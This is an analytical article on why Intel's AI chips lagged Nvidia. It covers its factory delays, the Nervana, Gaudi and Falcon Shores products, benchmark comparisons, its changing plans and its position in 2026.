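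An on-time Knights Hill probably would not have changed much in AI, because Nvidia would have been ahead even if Intel's more advanced process had worked. Aurora's planned peak was 180 petaflops, or 180 million billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, which is at most about 3.6 trillion per processor. Nvidia's V100 could do up to 7.8 trillion in 2017. TSMC made the V100 on a 12nm process that was no denser than the 14nm process Intel already had.

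Ponte Vecchio, the data-centre GPU that Intel had chosen as its first 7nm product, gives the manufacturing explanation more support. Intel said in its annual report for 2019 (*Form 10-K*) that it was on track to deliver the GPU at the end of 2021. After the 7nm delay, Intel turned to TSMC's 5nm process for the 16 tiles that do most of the arithmetic. The finished GPU combined 47 tiles made on several processes, and Intel launched it in January 2023.

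Ponte Vecchio could do up to about 840 trillion operations a second on 16-bit matrices, compared with 312 trillion for the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the end of 2021. By January 2023, Nvidia was selling the H100, which could do about 990 trillion. A version of Ponte Vecchio made on Intel's own 7nm process might have been slower, and Intel would still have had to persuade customers to move their software from CUDA, but because of the delay Intel missed about a year in which it could have offered the faster chip on paper.

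The Department of Energy had meanwhile redesigned Aurora around Ponte Vecchio, with a target of at least one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) in 2021. Intel finished installing the processors in June 2023, and Aurora passed an exaflop in May 2024. Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD CPUs and GPUs, had done so two years earlier. Besides the 7nm process, a late server CPU also held up Aurora. In July 2020, Intel had promised this CPU, Sapphire Rapids, for the second half of 2021, but it launched the chip in January 2023. Intel made Sapphire Rapids on an improved 10nm process that was by then in volume production, and it attributed part of the CPU's delay to extra testing.

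### The cost of owning factories

Factories also absorbed money that Intel could have spent on AI chips and software. Communications of the ACM compared capital spending as a share of revenue for 2023:

| Company | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $26 billion | 48% |
| TSMC | $31 billion | 45% |
| AMD | $546 million | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | $1.1 billion | 1.8% |

The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's advantage, because Nvidia helps pay for TSMC's factories through the price TSMC charges it for chips. But TSMC spreads the cost of a factory over many customers, including Apple and AMD, while Intel had to recover nearly all of it from its own products. In 2008, AMD decided it could not keep up with this spending and moved its factories into a new company.

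Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the years before 2020. In 2019 Intel had record revenue of $72 billion and spent $13.4 billion on research and development, more than Nvidia's entire revenue that year. It had $16.9 billion in free cash flow after $16.2 billion of capital investment, so it could afford both its factories and a serious GPU programme. High CPU sales hid the damage for several years. In the quarter when Intel announced the 7nm delay, revenue in its data-centre group rose 43% from a year earlier. By 2023 Intel's revenue had fallen to $54 billion and catching up in manufacturing had become more expensive, so it had to choose between factories and other projects.

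### What Nvidia's use of TSMC implies

A competitive AI chip needed good manufacturing, but any designer with enough money could buy it. Nvidia owns no chip factories and has used TSMC since 1998. Intel could have hired TSMC too, and eventually did for Ponte Vecchio. TSMC also made Intel's Gaudi accelerators, which still sold poorly. AMD had its AI chips made at TSMC as well, and it remained far behind Nvidia.

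A more serious problem for the manufacturing explanation is that Intel's delays came too late to explain how Nvidia took the lead. When Intel first missed its 10nm target in 2016, AlexNet was four years old and the main AI frameworks already relied on Nvidia's libraries. Until 2020, TSMC made Nvidia's leading AI chips on processes no denser than those Intel was using. The A100 was the first of these chips to use TSMC's 7nm process, and by then Nvidia's data-centre business was already bringing in billions of dollars a year. The delays better explain why Intel had no strong GPU to sell when demand for AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They also help explain Intel's losses in CPUs, where AMD used TSMC's 7nm process to take its customers.

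### Intel's factories in late 2026

Intel's manufacturing has improved but still loses money. In early 2025 the yield of 18A, now its most advanced process in production, was low and unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware. Tan put it at 70% in November 2026 but did not say which measure of yield he meant, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. The defect rate implied by that figure also depends on the size of the chip. In the simple model, a 70% yield implies about 0.36 defects per square centimetre for a 1 cm² chip, but less than 0.05 for an 8 cm² chip. Tan also announced a first outside customer for 18A without naming it, although the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use an improved version of the process, according to Stan (2026) in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*. Figures in Blackwood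 (2026), *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, indicate that the foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it from Intel's own product divisions. The division lost $1.9 billion, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, compared with $2.4 billion in the first quarter. Intel is also short of capacity after cancelling factories in three countries, as James (2026) reported in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, and Tan has made supplying more server CPUs an immediate priority. Intel's finance chief said in August that defects in the next process, 14A, were falling faster than expected, but the company's third-quarter results named no new outside customer for high-volume production on it.

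## Nervana, Gaudi and Falcon Shores: Intel's AI chips since 2016

TSMC made Nervana's training chip and every generation of Gaudi, so delays in Intel's own factories cannot explain why these chips sold poorly. This makes the chips a better test of the two remaining explanations, Nvidia's CUDA software and Intel's changes of plan.

### Nervana, Mellanox and Habana

In August 2016, while it was still promoting Xeon Phi for AI, Intel bought Nervana Systems, a two-year-old start-up with fewer than 50 employees. Intel did not disclose the price, but HotHardware's *Intel Sharpens AI Skills With $400 Million Purchase Of Nervana* cited a report of about $408 million. Nervana's AI software ran on Nvidia's GPUs, and the company had a design for its own training chip. *Why Intel Bought Artificial Intelligence Startup Nervana Systems* (Pressman, 2016) reported that Nervana's chief executive, Naveen Rao,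 expected customers to try the chip early in 2017.

Intel never sold that first chip. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch*, its software was difficult to write because the chip used an unusual number format in which a whole block of numbers shares one exponent. Intel launched a second chip, which used a more common 16-bit format, in November 2019.

Intel had meanwhile tried to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. When many chips train one model, they must exchange results after every step, and a slow network leaves them idle. Intel reportedly bid $6 billion in January 2019, but Nvidia won in March with $6.9 billion (Dobush, 2019, *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*). Mellanox had revenue of $1.1 billion in 2018. By early 2025 the business was bringing Nvidia more than $13 billion a year,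 according to Calcalist's *How Intel ruined an Israeli startup it bought for $2B*.

On 16 December 2019 Intel bought another Israeli company, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion. Habana already sold an inference chip, Goya, and was sending samples of its training chip, Gaudi, to large cloud companies. Intel (2019) promised that Habana would remain an independent unit under its own managers. It also forecast that the whole market for AI chips would exceed $25 billion by 2024, a figure that Calcalist later mistook for Intel's revenue target.

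At the end of January 2020, days after demonstrating Nervana's chips at a research conference, Intel stopped developing the training chip and said it would deliver the inference chip only to customers it had already promised. Intel cited advice from customers and the benefit of using one architecture for training and inference. Karl Freund, an analyst quoted by the trade publication DCD, wrote that Intel's engineers and large customers had found the Nervana chips too weak for demanding work. In one benchmark, a single Habana Goya chip from 2018 had beaten two of Nervana's new inference chips. WikiChip Fuse called the decision puzzling, since Nervana's training chip looked better on paper for large systems and nobody had published independent tests of either company's training chip.

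### How Gaudi differed from a GPU

A GPU such as the H100 spreads its matrix circuits across more than a hundred small processors, each of which can also run general code. The first Gaudi had one large matrix engine and eight programmable cores. *Benchmarking and In-depth Performance Study of Large Language Models on Habana Gaudi* (2023) describes how Gaudi's software sends matrix multiplications to the engine and other operations to the cores. The chip also had ten Ethernet ports, so customers could link many Gaudis with ordinary network equipment.

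This design uses less silicon for flexibility than a GPU, but it relies more on the compiler. In a language model, the attention step, which relates each word to the others, multiplies matrices, applies an exponential function to the results, and multiplies again. The exponentials run on Gaudi's small cores, and the matrix engine sits idle in the meantime unless the compiler overlaps them with other work. The compiler also prepared each program for inputs of a fixed size, so engineers had to pad sentences to a few standard lengths or wait while it prepared the program again.

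New methods also reached Gaudi late. In 2022 researchers at Stanford released FlashAttention, a much faster way to compute attention, as CUDA code. A Gaudi customer who wanted it had to wait for Intel's version or write one in Gaudi's dialect of C, which few programmers knew.

### Gaudi against Nvidia's chips

The best public comparison comes from MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit their own results, but they follow common rules and can examine one another's code. One test trains a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on a small part of its training data. Multiplying the time by the number of chips gives a rough measure of the work each chip does:

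| Test round | System | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 512 Nvidia H100s | 64 minutes | about 550 |
| June 2023 | 384 Gaudi 2s | 311 minutes | about 1,990 |
| November 2023 | 384 Gaudi 2s | 153 minutes | about 980 |
| June 2024 | 1,024 Gaudi 2s | 67 minutes | about 1,140 |

Between June and November 2023, Intel halved Gaudi 2's time in this test without changing the chip, mainly by adding software for 8-bit numbers. Gaudi 2 had included circuits for these numbers since its launch in May 2022, so customers waited about 18 months for the software that used them here. The Decoder concluded that Gaudi 2 had overtaken the A100, Nvidia's chip from 2020, and come much closer to the H100. Gaudi 2 still needed about 1.8 times as many chip-hours as the H100 had in June, so it made sense only for buyers who could get it at a much lower price.

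Academic tests also show good hardware with uneven software. *Performance Optimization and Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Models on Advanced Accelerators* (Nanda et al., 2026) compared one Gaudi 2 with one A100, running a small language model at five numerical precisions. Gaudi 2 was faster in nine of the ten reported timings, usually by a factor of about two. In the tenth, it took 707 seconds and the A100 took 199. A customer could not know in advance which combination of model and settings would be slow.

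Gaudi 3 arrived in late 2024 and was cheap for its theoretical speed. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists its peak speed as about 1,835 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and its price as about $15,000. Nvidia's H100 had little more than half that peak speed and cost $25,000 to $30,000, so Gaudi 3 cost less than a third as much per unit of peak speed. But Nvidia was then starting to ship the B200, which was faster than Gaudi 3 and had more than twice its memory bandwidth.

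Intel had a target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024. In August Gelsinger told investors that Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 had more than 20 customers, according to Reuters. In October he conceded that Intel would miss the target, and blamed hard-to-use software and the transition from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3.

### Two product lines, then none

Intel had hired Raja Koduri from AMD in 2017 to build GPUs, and it kept Habana outside his division. From 2020 to 2022 it was developing both Gaudi and the data-centre GPU Ponte Vecchio for many of the same customers. Former employees told Calcalist that Koduri's group received most of the development and marketing budget, and that a decision Habana used to make in a five-minute conversation now took three meetings with dozens of people. Nearly all of Habana's founders, managers and engineers had left by the end of 2024, many as soon as their four-year retention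 periods ended. The former employees had reason to blame Intel rather than their own chip, but Intel's announcements confirm that it was developing both chips.

Intel then tried to combine them in a chip called Falcon Shores. It first planned to put CPU and GPU circuits in one package, but in 2023 it changed the design to a GPU and postponed it to 2025. On 30 January 2025 Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then interim co-chief executive, announced that Intel would use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip and work on a successor, Jaguar Shores. Meyer (2025), in *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*, reported that Holthaus admitted Intel did not yet have a significant share of the market for AI chips in cloud data centres. Holthaus added that Gaudi had taught Intel "it's not enough to just deliver the silicon."

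Each decision left customers with software they could only partly reuse:

| Intel's decision | Intel's reason | Effect on a customer who had ported software |
|---|---|---|
| Ended Nervana's training chip, January 2020 | Advice from customers; one architecture for training and inference | Had to tune and test again for Gaudi, a very different design |
| Cancelled Rialto Bridge, the successor to Ponte Vecchio, March 2023 | Slower, two-yearly releases of data-centre GPUs | Had no newer Intel GPU to move to before 2025 |
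| Ended the Gaudi line with Gaudi 3, 2024 | Merger with the GPU line | Could keep standard PyTorch code, but not kernels written for Gaudi's cores |
| Withdrew Falcon Shores from sale, January 2025 | "Industry feedback" | Had no date for a successor to either line |

By a rough calculation, cancelling Gaudi 3's successors matters most to small buyers. Suppose ten engineers, each costing $400,000 a year, spend six months moving a company's software to Gaudi 3, at a total cost of $2 million. Each Gaudi 3 saves about $12,500 compared with an H100, so the company has to buy 160 to break even. If the same software ran on two further generations with similar savings, the company would need only about 53 chips from each of the three. Cancelling both successors triples the number of Gaudi 3 chips it needs to justify the move.

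A cloud company buying 50,000 chips would save $625 million, so the $2 million would hardly matter. But cloud companies rent most of their accelerators to other firms, each of which would have to move its own software. Amazon began renting out Gaudi chips in 2021 and advertised up to 40% better value than its GPU systems, but Gaudi still did not become popular.

### Were the changes of plan a cause?

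Dylan Patel's criticism that Intel lacked a "cohesive product strategy" fits the years when it was developing Gaudi and Ponte Vecchio at the same time. In his 2019 oral history, Gelsinger had pointed to Intel's culture, saying the company had "antibodies" that attacked the businesses it acquired. He said this before Intel bought Habana, so he wasn't making excuses for Gaudi. But most of the departures from Habana happened while he was chief executive.

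Intel's reputation for discarding flawed projects worried Oxide when it considered Tofino, the networking chip behind Cantrill's grievance, in about 2020. Oxide's main reservation was that Intel might kill the chip, but it bought Tofino anyway because it liked the technology. Intel stopped future development in 2023, gave Oxide a letter promising continued support, and ended the product the next year. Cantrill now refuses to use Intel's technology until its culture changes. The case supports the idea that cancellations cost Intel later sales, though it also shows that a good enough product could overcome a customer's distrust.

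Gaudi fits Cantrill's description less well than Nervana does. Intel sold three generations of Gaudi over about five years, and standard PyTorch code carried over from one to the next. Weak products also led to some of the changes of plan that later made customers wary, since Intel dropped Nervana's chip and Falcon Shores after customers had criticised them.

### Rivals without CUDA

AMD's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips could not run CUDA either. AMD sold more than $5 billion of data-centre GPUs in 2024, over ten times Intel's target for Gaudi but less than 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Its main product, the MI300X, could do about 30% more arithmetic at peak than the H100. But in an inference test in *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), it produced about 1,850 tokens (words or parts of words) a second at full power, compared with 2,190 for the H100 and 2,420 for the later H200. AMD's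 software was evidently wasting some of the hardware's speed too.

Unlike Gaudi, AMD's chips were GPUs, so its tools could translate much of a customer's CUDA code. AMD also benefited from having kept to one line of data-centre GPUs since 2020, and it found large buyers with strong engineering teams, including Microsoft and Meta. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD GPUs to use six gigawatts of power, although AMD had to offer OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares.

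Google's TPU is a more direct comparison because it also combines large matrix engines with smaller units for other operations. Google has used TPUs since 2015 and trained its Gemini models on them. Amazon's Trainium has a similar design. It comes from Annapurna Labs, which Avigdor Willenz, the entrepreneur behind Habana, co-founded and Amazon bought in 2015 for about $350 million. Amazon was Gaudi's first big cloud customer, but it was already preparing a replacement. It announced Trainium in December 2020, at the same event where it said it would offer Gaudi.

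Neither Google nor Amazon reports its chip revenue separately, but both companies' chips have been used on a much larger scale than Gaudi. By October 2025 Amazon had built a system of nearly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips for the AI company Anthropic. That month Anthropic also agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Google and Amazon had their own work to run on their chips, and each had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. This guaranteed enough use to justify the expense of writing the software their chips lacked. Intel had no large AI service of its own, so it had to persuade other companies to take the risk of using its chips.

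### The OpenAI talks

OpenAI might have become that kind of partner for Intel. In 2017 and 2018, the companies discussed Intel buying a 15% stake for $1 billion and taking another 15% if it made hardware for OpenAI at cost. Intel's data-centre unit did not want to sell at cost, according to Reuters.

Reuters reported that chief executive Bob Swan's doubts about generative AI helped to end the talks. However, Brian Krzanich was chief executive when the talks began, and he may have shared responsibility for the refusal. Swan, then Intel's finance chief, became interim chief executive when Krzanich resigned in June 2018, and the board gave him the job permanently in January 2019.

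The stake in OpenAI would have been worth a great deal, but it might not have saved Intel's AI chips. In 2018 Intel had only Nervana's unsold first chip and a second that was more than a year from launch, so OpenAI would have needed Nvidia's GPUs in the meantime. Still, Intel would have gained a demanding customer whose engineers could find faults in its chips and help fix the software.

### "Too late for us"

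In July 2025 Lip-Bu Tan told employees, "On training I think it is too late for us," explaining that Nvidia's position was too strong. According to Calcalist's *Intel CEO says it’s ‘too late’ to catch Nvidia in AI*, he wanted Intel to focus on AI in PCs and other devices, and on AI agents.

Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share. Intel would design x86 CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems, as well as PC chips that included Nvidia's graphics. If Nvidia still held all of these shares on 2 December 2026, they were worth about $12.8 billion. Under the agreement, Intel could earn money from Nvidia's success, but part of its CPU business would depend on a rival's GPUs.

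Intel's next AI chip, Crescent Island, is a GPU for inference, which it now sells as the GPU D-Series. Peddie (2026) reported in *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* that Intel planned to send customers samples in the second half of 2026. Intel still sells Gaudi 3, and Jaguar Shores remains a longer-term project. *Crescent Island*, Intel's August slides by Mohan and Jiang (2026), also includes a data-centre chip from the start-up SambaNova, so customers again have several designs to choose from.

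Crescent Island's main attraction is its memory. It can have up to 480 GB, although Intel's own card has 160 GB (Killian, 2026, *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*). Intel uses the cheaper kind of memory found in laptops, so a large model can fit on one air-cooled card. But the card reads only 1.5 trillion bytes a second, less than half the rate of the H100 from 2022. A model with 300 billion parameters, the largest that Intel says will fit on one card, takes up 150 GB at 4 bits per parameter. If the model needs all of its parameters for every token, the card has to read all 150 GB each time and can produce at most ten tokens a second for one user. The limit is often less severe, because the card can serve several users with each reading and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Each of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs can do about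 13 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second at peak, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. Intel is aiming at companies that want to run large models cheaply in ordinary servers.

### CPUs for AI agents

AI has helped Intel most in 2026 through its old product, the CPU. When an AI agent writes a program, searches a database or opens a web page, a GPU runs the model but a CPU usually carries out the action. An executive quoted in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) said some new data centres for agents need as many CPUs as GPUs.

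Intel (2026) reported flat revenue of $52.9 billion for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $2.9 billion higher than a year earlier, as data-centre revenue rose by about $3.2 billion and PC revenue fell. Intel still lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). Its adjusted results, however, which exclude items such as restructuring costs and share-based pay, showed a profit in every quarter.

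Intel could have sold more server CPUs if it had been able to make more. Tan attributed the shortfall to low yield and slow production on the Intel 3 process, an industry-wide shortage of a packaging material, and an October explosion at an Israeli factory that killed two workers and will reduce shipments of 10nm server CPUs. The AI boom has also hurt Intel's PC business by using up memory chips and making PCs more expensive. Intel expects its PC sales to fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth.
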